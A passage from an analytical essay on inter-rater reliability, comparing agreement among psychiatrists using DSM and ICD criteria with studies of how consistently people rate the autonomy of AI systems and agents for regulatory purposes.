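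Such criteria are called "operational" because they specify what a clinician must find before making a diagnosis. Many list symptoms and require a minimum number. For example, DSM-5, published in 2013, lists 11 symptoms of alcohol use disorder. A patient with two or three has a mild disorder, four or five a moderate disorder, and six or more a severe disorder. DSM-III also ranked disorders, so a diagnosis of schizophrenia, for instance, took precedence over one of anxiety.

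The Feighner criteria were precise partly because they left difficult patients undiagnosed. They included a category for undiagnosed psychiatric illness, and Surís and colleagues report that one of the criteria's developers found it applied to as many as a third of cases. Researchers can exclude such patients from a study, but a regulator could hardly leave a third of AI agents unclassified.

To test DSM-III, Spitzer's team invited clinicians around the United States to each diagnose several patients alongside a colleague and send in the results. *DSM-III field trials* (Spitzer, Forman and Nee, 1979) reported on the first 281 adults. For the main psychiatric disorders, overall kappa was 0.78 when two clinicians shared an interview and 0.66 when they held separate ones. For personality and developmental disorders, it was 0.61 and 0.54. Later writers usually quote an overall kappa of 0.72 for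 the main disorders. The gap between shared and separate interviews gives only a rough idea of how much disagreement came from differences in information and changes in the patient, because a clinician who sits in on a colleague's interview can often guess the colleague's diagnosis from the questions.

Spitzer and colleagues concluded that DSM-III was generally more reliable than earlier editions, and many psychiatrists came to regard the problem as solved. Kirk and Kutchins dispute this. No study had directly compared DSM-III with its predecessors, and some of the highest kappas came from very small samples. In the first phase of the trials, six of the 13 kappas for children's disorders were a perfect 1.0, but three of those were based on a single patient. In most of the comparisons Kirk and Kutchins could make, average agreement fell in the second phase. A companion study with written cases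 also produced lower agreement, although it gave every clinician the same information.

The trials also counted agreement on broad classes of disorder. If one clinician diagnosed paranoid personality disorder and the other narcissistic personality disorder, they agreed perfectly that the patient had a personality disorder. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* (Acklin and Velasquez, 2021) cites a study of 100 people in which kappa was 0.60 for schizophrenia but 0.98 for the wider group of schizophrenia-like disorders. A trial of an autonomy scale could similarly improve agreement by merging levels 3 and 4, but the result would be useless for a law that treated those levels differently.

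A 1992 study tested written criteria under more favorable conditions. Some of the main developers of DSM-III and its revision selected experienced clinicians at seven sites, trained them repeatedly and gave them a structured interview to follow. According to Kirk and Kutchins, average kappa was 0.61 among 390 psychiatric patients and 0.37 among 202 people who were not patients. Agreement was probably lower in the second group partly because most disorders are rare among non-patients. But even among patients, agreement was only slightly better than the 0.52 in the 1974 review, after two decades of work on criteria, interviews and training.

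### The DSM-5 field trials

The trials for DSM-5 were a harder test. Regier and colleagues ran them at seven centres for adults and four for children in the United States and Canada. They assigned each patient at random to two clinicians, who interviewed the patient separately, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. The clinicians conducted the interviews in their usual way and then recorded the symptoms on a computerised checklist. The two interviews were scheduled between four hours and two weeks apart, to leave little time for the patient's condition to change.

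The DSM-5 trials included patients with unclear symptoms or several disorders at once, whom earlier trials had often left out. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) describes how the researchers also sampled patients by type of disorder, which gave them enough of the rarer cases to estimate kappa with reasonable precision.

They obtained usable results for 15 adult diagnoses and eight for children. They rated five of the 23 as "very good" (kappa of 0.60 to 0.79), nine as "good" (0.40 to 0.59), six as "questionable" (0.20 to 0.39) and three as "unacceptable" (below 0.20). Eight further diagnoses had too few patients for a precise estimate at any site. The adult results included these:

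| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 and 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34 and 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 and 0.50 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | one site |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.13 and 0.42 |
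| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 | −0.04 and 0.19 |

Major depression and generalised anxiety are among the most common psychiatric diagnoses, so their low kappas drew the most attention. If two clinicians each diagnose a disorder in a share P of patients, the chance that the second would confirm a diagnosis by the first is kappa + P × (1 − kappa). At the Houston site, kappa for major depression was 0.25 and clinicians diagnosed it in 36% of patients. The second clinician would therefore confirm about 52% of the first clinician's diagnoses, and would find depression in about 27% of the patients the first had not diagnosed with it. The corresponding figures would be 36% and 16% for generalised anxiety at the Philadelphia site, and 82% and 13% for post-traumatic stress disorder at Houston.

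Regier and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to patients who have several disorders at once. One clinician might diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, anxiety and an alcohol problem in the same patient, while another attributes every symptom to post-traumatic stress disorder. They would agree on that diagnosis and disagree on the other three, and the Houston results fit this pattern. DSM-III had suppressed some of these disagreements by ranking disorders, which determined which diagnosis took precedence. Later editions removed most of the ranking because it discarded useful clinical information.

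New wording could not explain the result for depression, because its criteria had not changed since DSM-IV. For generalised anxiety, the researchers tried both the old and the new criteria and got similar kappas. The DSM-IV trials had used carefully selected patients, highly trained clinicians and structured research interviews, often on videotape, so much of the apparent fall in reliability may be due to the harder test in the DSM-5 field trials. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* (2020) is consistent with this explanation. Hoyer, Voss and colleagues used a scripted interview for DSM-5 disorders with 60 people twice and obtained kappas of 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalised anxiety. The people and the time period covered by the diagnoses differed from those in the field trials, so the script may not account for all of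 the difference in kappa. Kappa for social anxiety was only 0.29, so the script did not help with every disorder.

The differences between sites are harder to explain. Clinicians in Minnesota and San Antonio used the same checklist and the same criteria for bipolar I disorder, but kappa was 0.73 in Minnesota and 0.27 in San Antonio. For a new childhood diagnosis of severe, persistent irritability, kappa was 0.49 at a site that recruited mainly hospital inpatients, and 0.06 and 0.11 at two sites that recruited mainly outpatients. Regier and colleagues suggest that clinicians can diagnose the severe form more reliably, especially when they observe a child over time. A trial at one well-run centre would have given the wrong impression of how the criteria worked elsewhere, and a single trial of an autonomy scale could be just as misleading.

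### How reliable is reliable enough?

The argument about what these results meant began in early 2012, before anyone had seen them, when Helena Kraemer, the statistician who designed the trials, and colleagues on the DSM-5 task force set out what psychiatrists should expect. According to Mad in America's *How Reliable is the DSM-5?*, they wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be almost miraculous and one between 0.6 and 0.8 a cause for celebration. They considered 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable.

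Kraemer and colleagues defended these expectations by comparing psychiatry with the rest of medicine. When two doctors separately examined the same patients, kappas were 0.36 to 0.60 for diagnosing anaemia from the inner eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections and 0.07 to 0.26 for findings from pelvic examinations. Doctors routinely act on such findings, so it seemed unreasonable to demand higher agreement from psychiatrists, who rely largely on what patients tell them. Kraemer's group also thought the DSM-III results were inflated, because clinicians in those trials had chosen which patients to assess and nobody had checked that they worked independently.

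Critics thought the task force was lowering the standard to excuse bad results. One wrote in Psychiatric Times that the commentary was meant to prepare readers for bad news, and others argued in the same magazine that accepting kappas of 0.2 to 0.4 would set psychiatry back more than 30 years, to the time of DSM-II. The DSM-III trials supported their case, since clinicians in ordinary practice had reached a kappa of 0.66 with separate interviews. The comparison with medicine was also weaker than it looked, because the researchers who studied skin infections had called their own kappas poor.

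When the results came out, the task force's chair, David Kupfer, told Psychiatric News (2012) that most diagnoses had "good to very good reliability". Fourteen of the 23 diagnoses did by the trials' own labels. But the DSM-III team had reserved "good" for kappas above 0.7, which only major neurocognitive disorder exceeded. A kappa of 0.5, typical of the categories that Spitzer and Fleiss had called "no better than fair" in 1974, now counted as "good". The published report was a little stricter than Kraemer's forecast, since it called kappas from 0.2 to 0.4 "questionable" instead of acceptable.

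Kraemer was probably right that the DSM-5 trials gave a more realistic picture of ordinary practice than earlier ones. The harder test explains the low kappas but doesn't make them adequate. Other doctors' agreement about eyelids and skin shows only what is common in medicine. Whether a kappa of 0.28 is adequate for depression depends on the consequences of a wrong label. A clinician can change the wrong treatment a month later, but a court verdict is much harder to reverse. A regulator would do well to set the required level of agreement before a reliability trial, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results.

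Courts already rely on psychiatric judgement, but examiners often disagree. In Hawaii, judges in felony cases can appoint three examiners to report independently on whether a defendant was criminally responsible. Acklin and Velasquez describe a study of 150 such reports, covering 50 cases, in which all three examiners agreed in 23 cases (46%). In later work on these panels, kappa was about 0.39, which would be at the top of the "questionable" range under the DSM-5 labels.

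### A survey of 1,038 doctors

The largest recent study removed most of the obstacles to agreement that remained in the DSM-5 trials. Boberg and colleagues surveyed 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries in Europe and South America. Each doctor received two of nine vignettes, or written cases, and chose a diagnosis for each from a list of 30 disorders in the ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification. Each vignette was written to meet the criteria for one disorder and was identical for every doctor apart from translation and small local changes. Doctors therefore couldn't disagree because a patient had changed or had told them different things.

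Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48). Beck's pairs had agreed 54% of the time in 1962. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since Beck's psychiatrists interviewed real patients and used a different manual, but it does not suggest that half a century of written criteria had transformed everyday diagnosis.

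Experience made little difference to agreement. Alpha was 0.50 for psychiatrists and 0.45 for both trainees and other doctors, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agreement also did not differ significantly between doctors with less than five years of experience and those with fifteen or more. If the same were true of people who assess AI agents, requiring more years of experience would do little to make their ratings consistent.

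Agreement varied widely from case to case. For a typical case of bipolar disorder, 94% of doctors chose the same diagnosis, so two of them would agree nearly 90% of the time. Agreement was lowest for a case of schizotypal disorder, a condition related to schizophrenia. Only 38% of doctors recognised it, while 21% chose autism, 13% schizophrenia and 10% depression, so two doctors would agree little more than 20% of the time. Four of the nine vignettes described schizophrenia or schizotypal disorder, which the doctors found hardest, so a different selection of cases could have raised or lowered the overall alpha considerably.

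The disagreements also followed a pattern. In one schizophrenia case, 41% of doctors diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia. In another, 45% chose a personality disorder and 43% schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues think many doctors focused on the most striking symptoms, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to the psychotic symptoms that should have decided the diagnosis. Under the ICD-10, the higher-ranking disorder takes precedence in such cases, but doctors did not apply this rule consistently.

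If enough doctors voted on a case, their random mistakes would cancel out, but a shared habit of reading cases in a particular way would not, and the panel might settle confidently on the wrong answer. The coding agent from the opening example, with its comment box, could divide assessors in the same way. Adding assessors would give a more precise measure of that division but would not resolve it. A rule about which feature takes precedence might resolve it, provided that assessors followed it.

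Boberg and colleagues suggest that agreement in ordinary clinics is probably lower still, because real patients do not arrive with the relevant facts already selected. The short list of diagnoses and the grouping of related disorders also made agreement easier. But the researchers did not tell the doctors to work through the criteria systematically. The survey therefore measures how doctors diagnose when a manual exists, and is weaker evidence of how well they would agree if they checked every criterion in turn. A regulator could require assessors of AI agents to check every criterion and record their answers.

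### Agreement and validity

Some psychiatrists believe that written criteria increased agreement but made diagnoses less valid. Clinicians can easily agree on how many weeks a symptom has lasted, but find it harder to agree on a subtle change in how a patient experiences the world, even if that change is more informative about the illness. Criteria written to maximise agreement will therefore tend to include the duration and leave out the experience. In *The psychiatric interview*, Nordgaard and colleagues argue that the criteria became an official catalogue of symptoms, while the features left out of it "largely went into oblivion".

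Nordgaard is also the last author of the 2026 survey, which matters when interpreting its accuracy figures. The doctors matched the survey's reference diagnoses in 66% of their answers, but those diagnoses depend on its authors' view of which symptoms are decisive. The alpha of 0.48 does not have this weakness, because it compares the doctors only with one another.

Committees also had to decide which disorders to include, sometimes on thin evidence. In *Robert Spitzer's legacy*, Tyrer (2018) recalls joking in a lecture that borderline personality disorder had entered DSM-III only on the chairman's casting vote. Spitzer called out from the audience, "Don't you believe in democracy?"

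Defenders of the criteria, including Spitzer and Fleiss, reply that psychiatry could not establish valid diagnoses without agreement. If doctors in New York and London meant different things by schizophrenia, no study could establish how the illness progressed or which drugs helped. The St. Louis group also never treated agreement as sufficient. Two of its leaders, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, proposed five kinds of evidence for testing a diagnosis: a clear clinical description, rules that separate it from other disorders, family studies, laboratory findings and follow-up studies of how patients fared. They expected psychiatrists to revise the criteria as the evidence came in.

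This reply justifies the first step, but the later ones have gone less well. In *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Kendell and Jablensky (2003) found little evidence that natural boundaries separate most mental disorders from each other or from normality. Symptoms seem to vary continuously, but a manual has to set cutoffs. They argue that a category can still be useful for predicting outcomes or choosing treatment without marking a natural division.

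Autonomy levels will probably need a similar defence. No obvious natural gap separates an agent that consults its user from one that merely seeks approval, and developers can build almost anything in between. A regulator needs to show that agents above the line cause more harm, or are harder to stop, than agents below it, but does not need to show that level 4 is a natural kind. Psychiatry's experience suggests gathering that evidence alongside the reliability tests. Kirk and Kutchins argue that psychiatrists focused on reliability in the 1970s partly because it looked like the easier problem, at a time when critics were questioning whether mental illness was a valid concept.

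### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents should be easier to examine than psychiatric patients. A developer can freeze a version of an agent and give two assessors identical copies, with the same records of its past actions. The assessors can run it repeatedly on the same tasks from the same starting state, which psychiatrists cannot do with a patient. They can also test what happens when nobody answers its requests for approval. Used properly, these methods would remove most of the disagreement that arises because assessors have different information or the case changes between assessments. Some disagreement would remain, because an agent may act differently on two runs of the same task and the version on the market may change after the assessment.

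The videotape study and the 2026 survey gave all their participants the same information, and the participants still disagreed. Assessors with access to an agent's code and records will still have to decide which features should determine its level. The comparison with psychiatry is strongest here, because an agent with features of two levels presents the same difficulty as a patient with symptoms of two disorders. The statistics are less comparable, because the doctors in the survey chose among 30 diagnoses, whereas an assessor of autonomy would choose among about five ordered levels, or between two options at a legal threshold. An alpha of 0.48 for psychiatric vignettes therefore does not predict how reliable an autonomy scale would be.

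Developers' interests make the AI case harder. Most patients want an accurate diagnosis, although some have reasons to exaggerate or hide symptoms, such as a criminal trial. A developer usually gains from a lower autonomy level, writes the documentation and may choose and pay the assessor. Acklin and Velasquez cite forensic psychology research by Murrie and colleagues that found "adversarial allegiance", the tendency of experts to score and interpret assessments in favour of the side that hired them. Those experts were using standard assessment instruments, so a structured scale is not enough to prevent the problem.

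Developers can also redesign an agent to fall just short of a threshold, which patients cannot do with their symptoms. A software company can add or remove an approval step in an afternoon. If a legal duty began at level 4, many agents would probably end up just below it. Assessors are least likely to agree on those cases, so a scale that performed well in a trial before the law took effect could become less reliable afterwards.

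## An experiment in which members of the public classified AI systems

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, ran an early direct test of autonomy ratings for AI. The US Department of Homeland Security and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, both wanted a standard way to describe AI systems for policy purposes, and CSET helped develop several candidate frameworks. In the test, 361 online workers in the United States used four of these frameworks to classify real systems (Aiken 2021, *Classifying AI Systems*).

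### How the experiment worked

CSET recruited the workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Only 13% said they were highly familiar with AI. Each person read one framework and applied it to three to five systems, each described in a few sentences. Participants took 11 minutes on average to complete the survey, which produced 1,831 classifications in total. The systems included Aegis, which detects incoming missiles and fires interceptors at them, AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, and C-CORE, which finds icebergs in satellite images.

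Every framework had a scale for autonomy and one for impact, meaning the harm or benefit that could follow from a system's decisions.

| Framework | Tested in | Autonomy levels | Other dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | September 2020 | high, medium, low, none | impact |
| B | December 2020 | significant, some, minimal | impact |
| C | December 2020 | action, decision, perception | impact |
| D | December 2020 | high, medium, low | impact and seven others |

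Aiken called a label "consistent" if at least 65% of users chose the same level, and "accurate" if at least 65% chose the level experts had given the system. Usually three to five experts had classified each system, and CSET combined their answers into one.

If 65% of users choose one of three levels and the rest split evenly between the other two, two users picked at random will agree only 48% of the time. None of the results are corrected for agreement by chance.

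### Impact was easier to classify than autonomy

Framework C did best of the three frameworks with two dimensions. Its users gave five of eight systems a consistent impact level, but only two a consistent autonomy level. Their individual answers matched the experts' on 73% of impact labels and 48% of autonomy labels. The gap was similar for Framework D, whose users gave five of seven systems a consistent impact level and one a consistent autonomy level.

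The mix of systems might explain the difference in agreement, since raw agreement on impact would be higher if most of the systems had a similar impact. The number of options does not explain it, because both frameworks had three levels of impact and three of autonomy.

The size of the gap also depends on the 65% threshold. When Aiken lowered it to a simple majority, the share of systems with a consistent autonomy level tripled for Framework D and more than doubled for Frameworks B and C, reaching at least five of the eight systems for C. Users often leaned towards one autonomy level without 65% of them choosing it.

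CSET's early notes, published by the OECD (2021), listed autonomy among the dimensions that users classified well. The notes covered the first 38 people to use Framework D. For all but two systems, a majority of them matched the experts on autonomy. In the final results, no system in Framework D had an autonomy label that was both consistent and accurate. The final results used a stricter threshold, which probably accounts for part of the reversal.

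Users agreed most about the autonomy of systems at the top of the scale. They rated Aegis, which fires without waiting for a human, consistently and accurately in Frameworks A, B and C. They agreed much less about a tool that scores the quality of face images and one that helps aircraft crews spot people in the water. In one version of Framework A, two users agreed on the autonomy of these systems only 28% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen among its four levels at random.

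C-CORE shows why systems lower on the scale are harder to classify. It identifies an object in a satellite image, estimates its size and position, and automatically enters the results in a marine safety database that officials consult. Its autonomy could be rated high if entering data counts as an action, medium if identifying an iceberg counts as a prediction for humans to act on, or low if the system is considered to supply information for officials' decisions. Users of Framework D did not reach a consistent answer.

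In Framework D, 76% of users agreed that Caster, a system that predicts harmful drug interactions, had medium autonomy, while the experts gave it low autonomy. In the questionnaire for CSET's *Classifying AI Systems*, a medium system provides "predictions or recommendations for human action", and a low one identifies information for human decision-making. According to the description, Caster predicts interactions and scientists evaluate its output, so the users' answer fits the written definition at least as well as the experts'.

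Cases like this make the accuracy figures hard to interpret. Aiken considers accuracy the weaker of the two measures, because the experts sometimes disagreed and did not know everything about the systems.

### Whether rubrics and descriptive labels helped

In the September round, CSET gave some users of Framework A a rubric, a grid that briefly described each combination of autonomy and impact. Users without the rubric matched the experts on 43% of labels, and users with it did significantly better. This is the experiment's best evidence about how to improve a framework, because CSET assigned people at random and changed nothing else.

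The comparison uses 970 labels from users without the rubric and 850 from users with it, but each person supplied ten labels. If the statistical test treated every label as independent, it overstated the strength of the evidence. With that many independent labels, a difference of about four percentage points would have been statistically significant.

The rubric's benefit for classifying autonomy is doubtful. For the eight systems that CSET used only in the September round, the rubric raised the number of consistent and accurate impact labels from three to five, but Aiken reports no consistent and accurate autonomy labels with or without it. The 28% agreement on the face-image and rescue systems also came from users who had the rubric.

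Aiken also concludes that users classified autonomy better when the levels were called "action", "decision" and "perception" instead of "high", "medium" and "low". That conclusion rests on a comparison of Framework C with Framework A, which differed in much more than labels. Framework A had an extra level, longer definitions and none of the worked examples that came with Framework C. Different people used Framework A, three months earlier, and CSET randomised users only within each round.

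Frameworks B and C provide a much cleaner test because they had the same definitions and worked examples, and CSET randomly assigned people to them in the same round. The main difference was that B called the autonomy levels "significant", "some" and "minimal". Aiken found only slight differences in how consistently users of the two frameworks classified autonomy, and average accuracy was similar. Framework C had more consistent labels overall, but better names for the autonomy levels can hardly explain that, because the advantage was mainly in impact, for which the two frameworks had identical scales.

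Aiken attributes the improvement over Framework A to shorter definitions and to removing the "no autonomy" level. Removing a level can raise agreement by itself. CSET's later summary, OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*, reports only "some evidence" for descriptive labels. Such labels may be worth using because they are easy to understand, but this experiment gives little reason to expect them to make ratings more reliable.

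### Lay users, short descriptions and older systems

A regulator would probably use trained assessors, who might agree more often than online workers. CSET also recruited 11 US government staff, who matched the experts on 58% of labels, compared with 52% for the online workers. Their labels were also more consistent for impact (57% of cases) than for autonomy (29%). Only four to six of them rated each system, so these figures are very rough. Online workers who said they knew more about AI were no more accurate than the others.

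The short descriptions helped agreement by giving everyone the same information, as the psychiatric vignettes did, but a few sentences may leave out the fact that determines a system's level, so readers have to guess. Aiken found that classifications varied more when a description did not specify how people used the system. In the users' written comments, the most common criticism was that the definitions were unclear, followed by requests for more examples.

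Irrelevant details can also affect how people rate autonomy. In an experiment reported in *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (2025), participants read about a human or robot car salesperson who offered a discount. On average, they rated the autonomy of sellers described as autonomous at 5.44 and that of the others at 3.81. This description had the largest effect, but participants rated sellers who offered a small discount as slightly more autonomous than those who offered a large one (4.75 against 4.50). An assessor who relies on a developer's description could be influenced in similar ways.

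The biggest obstacle to applying these results to AI agents is the kind of system tested. Most produced a score, an alert or a prediction for a human to use. AlphaGo Zero came closest to an agent, but it could only play Go. The coding agent from the opening example would fit either "action" or "decision" in Framework C, depending on whether it was editing files or changing the live database. The users in CSET's experiment struggled to agree even though they rarely faced that problem.

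### The OECD's public test

The OECD (2022) tested an expanded version of Framework D before publishing its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*. The published framework has four autonomy levels:

- **None:** the system cannot act on its output, and a human uses or ignores it.
- **Low:** the system acts if a human agrees.
- **Medium:** the system acts unless a human vetoes it.
- **High:** the system acts without human involvement.

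The two assessors of the coding agent disagreed about whether a user's silence counts as approval. Under these definitions, an agent that shows its plan and goes ahead unless somebody objects has medium autonomy. But the levels do not match those in CSET's version of Framework D, which gave medium autonomy to a system that only makes recommendations. Such a system has no autonomy under the OECD's published definitions, but the OECD's experts nevertheless rated a credit-scoring system that makes recommendations about loans as having low autonomy.

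In June 2021, the OECD invited people from government, business, civil society and universities to classify AI systems in an online survey. The survey received more than 850 responses, but only 151 were complete classifications of one of its seven example systems. The OECD measured consistency by the share of respondents who gave the same answer. This share averaged 56% for autonomy and 70% for risks to human rights and democratic values. Both questions had three possible answers. Of the 24 criteria with a published average, only data quality scored lower than autonomy, and one other criterion tied with autonomy.

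The results for individual systems were as follows, where "high" means that more than 65% of answers were the same and "medium" means more than 50%:

| System | Complete responses | Consistency on autonomy | Consistency on human rights risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation engine | 51 | Low | Medium |
| AlphaGo Zero | 28 | High | High |
| Credit scoring | 26 | Low | High |
| Voice assistant | 17 | Medium | Medium |
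| Face-image quality | 12 | Medium | Medium |
| Caster | 10 | Medium | High |
| C-CORE | 7 | Low | High |

Some of these groups were very small, and people who finish a long survey may be unusually knowledgeable or patient. Several of the systems also came from CSET's experiment, so any peculiarities of those examples could affect both tests. Still, a different group also found autonomy harder to classify than impact, which makes it less likely that the gap in CSET's results was due to who took part.

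The OECD concluded that respondents classified specific applications, such as credit scoring, more consistently than general ones, such as voice assistants. But no answer about the credit-scoring system's autonomy won a majority, so knowing exactly what a system is for does not necessarily reveal how much it does without a human.

The OECD assumed that respondents gave inconsistent answers because some questions required detailed knowledge of a system. It therefore marked criteria such as data structure, which had an average consistency of 60%, for use only where "objective and consistent information is available". It did not mark autonomy, although answers about autonomy were less consistent on average. The survey offered three answers on autonomy, but the published framework has four levels, so the results do not show how reliably people would use the final scale.

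### Later studies of legal risk categories

Two later studies tested the risk categories of the EU AI Act, which depend mainly on what a system is for. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions*, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) asked nine people in legal jobs to sort 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices into three levels of risk. Three people rated each use, and all three agreed on 48% of the uses, so two raters agreed at most about 65% of the time. The raters had all seen the level an AI model chose, which probably increased agreement.

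In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave 78 employees of a large company an online tool that guided them through the Act's categories. The employees opened definitions and examples more often than any other help. Some struggled with terms such as "safety component", and several considered how somebody might misuse a system when the question was about its intended use. Most classified a system from their own work, so the study could not measure whether two people would give the same system the same label. The study supports providing definitions and examples, but does not establish that they improve agreement.

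Raters can agree closely on an autonomy scale when the material is simpler. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), two researchers and a panel of AI models used a five-level scale to rate developers' written statements about how much autonomy they would accept from AI, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. Those statements were already about autonomy, whereas an assessor of a real system has to infer autonomy from the system's behavior.

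## Studies in which researchers and experts rated autonomy

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) assessed the autonomy of ten applications using their source code. Source code gives an assessor much more information than the short descriptions shown to the online workers in CSET's experiment.

### Reading the code that runs an agent

An AI agent combines a language model with "orchestration" code, which passes text to and from the model, gives it tools and determines when it consults a person. Cihon and colleagues rated this code without running the agents. Code inspection is cheaper than a live test, cannot cause harm, and can begin before an agent is released. However, it misses behaviour that appears only in use, and it requires access to code that companies often keep private.

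All ten applications used AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents. Three researchers rated each application on five attributes, each with three levels. Two of the attributes, actions and environment, determine an agent's impact, and the other three determine how well people can oversee it.

| Attribute | Low autonomy | Middle | High autonomy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
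| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible but limited | No set end | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Isolated from the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer | 0.60 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 0.47 |
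| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools | Can run any code | 0.30 |

Kappa for all the ratings together was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call "substantial". They did not combine the five attributes into an overall level, so the study does not show how often assessors would agree on an overall level.

Actions were hard to rate because AutoGen's settings do not show everything an agent can do. For example, a developer might switch off the setting that controls code execution but add a custom tool that runs commands another way. An assessor who relies on the setting would choose a lower level than one who reads the tool's code. When rating observability, the researchers struggled to distinguish logs that help a developer fix faults from information that helps a user follow what the agent is doing. The environment was also hard to rate, since an agent with restricted access might still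 reach other systems through their programming interfaces.

### A worked rating

The human-in-the-loop attribute looks simple to rate. An AutoGen application can contain several sub-agents, each with a setting called "human_input_mode". The assessor rates the application low if its sub-agents are set to "always", which makes them ask for human input after every step, and high if they are set to "never". The application gets the middle rating if its sub-agents are set to "terminate", which lets them continue until someone tells them to stop, or if they have a mix of these settings.

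Two of the applications were Dream Team, which develops software, and GraphRAG, which reasons from data. Cihon and colleagues describe both as having one sub-agent that involves a human, while the sub-agents that carry out the work do not. Under the written rule, both should therefore receive a middle rating, but the researchers' consensus rating was high for Dream Team and low for GraphRAG. They may have considered whether the human was a fallback or the main source of input, which the rule does not mention. Assessors working separately could easily rate such cases differently.

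Assessors can also agree on the setting and still misjudge the agent's autonomy. Even when the setting is "always", an agent may continue after a delay if its developer has configured an automatic reply. Like the coding agent with the comment box, it treats silence as permission. Assessors who checked only the setting would all wrongly rate its autonomy as low.

The number of times an agent requests approval also doesn't establish how autonomous it is. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on what kind of action the human is approving.

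### Why the pooled figure looks better

The overall kappa of 0.64 is higher than the kappas for three of the five attributes and well above their average of 0.54. This can happen because kappa depends on the agreement expected by chance, which changes when the attributes are pooled.

Suppose two assessors rated every application high on actions and low on observability without opening the code. Their pooled kappa would be a perfect 1 because they had the same general impression of each attribute, even though they had not distinguished one application from another.

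The real ratings have a milder version of this pattern. By consensus, eight of the ten applications were high on actions and none were high on observability. If these consensus ratings are a fair guide to how often the researchers used each level, their approximate raw agreement can be recovered from the published kappas:

| Attribute | Kappa | Estimated chance agreement | Estimated raw agreement |
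|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Human in the loop | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Environment | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Observability | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Actions | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Average raw agreement is about 0.79. Of the 50 pooled consensus ratings, 10 are low, 15 middle and 25 high, so chance agreement is only 0.38. The pooled kappa would be about 0.66, close to the published figure.

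*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports the same problem and gives the same explanation. Fleiss' kappa among its human raters was 0.54 when pooled, 0.63 for completeness, and only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevance, clarity and keeping to the scope.

On these estimates, the researchers agreed about actions nearly as often as about orchestration. Kappa was much lower for actions mainly because almost every application had the same rating. The low figure still matters, because if one researcher gave an application the middle rating for actions, the chance that another would do the same was only about 44%. Under a law that applied only to agents rated high, a second assessor would overturn more than half of the exemptions granted by the first.

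All these figures are rough because the researchers rated only ten applications. The estimated raw agreement for actions implies that they disagreed on about three applications, so one more or one fewer disagreement would have changed kappa considerably.

### Rating tasks instead of systems

In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope et al., 2025), experts rated how much human involvement a task needs when an AI agent does it. The paper's "Human Agency Scale" runs opposite to most autonomy scales. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, at H3 the human and agent are equal partners, and at H5 the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

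The 52 experts were AI researchers and engineers with experience with language models or agents. They rated 844 tasks from a US government database of occupations, such as analysing financial statements to judge the risk of lending money. At least two experts independently rated each task on the level of human involvement feasible with current technology, and on how far AI could automate it. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51 for human involvement and 0.54 for automation. Both are well below 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff recommended for drawing tentative conclusions.

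The experts could disagree about the task, about what current agents can do, or about what the levels mean. A task such as analysing financial statements covers many different jobs, and an expert on language models may know little about lending. The definitions also mix the question of how to get the best performance (H2 and H3) with the question of whether the agent can manage without a human at all (H4 and H5). An agent that can complete a task alone but does it better with a partner fits parts of both H1 and H3.

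Shao and colleagues also used additional reviews to keep the standard deviation of each task's ratings at or below 1. If two experts' ratings differed by three levels, a third rating could not lower the standard deviation to 1. Someone would have had to revise or replace a rating, or several more experts would have had to rate the task.

This kind of review can greatly increase measured agreement. Suppose two experts rate 100 tasks and each uses the five levels equally often. They agree on 50 tasks, differ by one level on 30 and differ by three levels on 20. The average squared difference is 2.1, compared with 4 expected by chance, so alpha for numerical ratings is about 0.48. If a review narrows the 20 large disagreements to one level and the overall spread of ratings stays the same, alpha rises to about 0.88, even though the experts' independent judgement has not improved.

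Shao and colleagues do not say whether they calculated alpha before or after the additional reviews. If they calculated it afterward, 0.51 probably overstates how well the experts agreed at first. Alpha could be that low even after the reviews, because limiting the size of disagreements doesn't ensure agreement beyond chance. For example, two experts who chose between H3 and H4 by tossing a coin would always be within one level of each other, but their alpha would be about zero.

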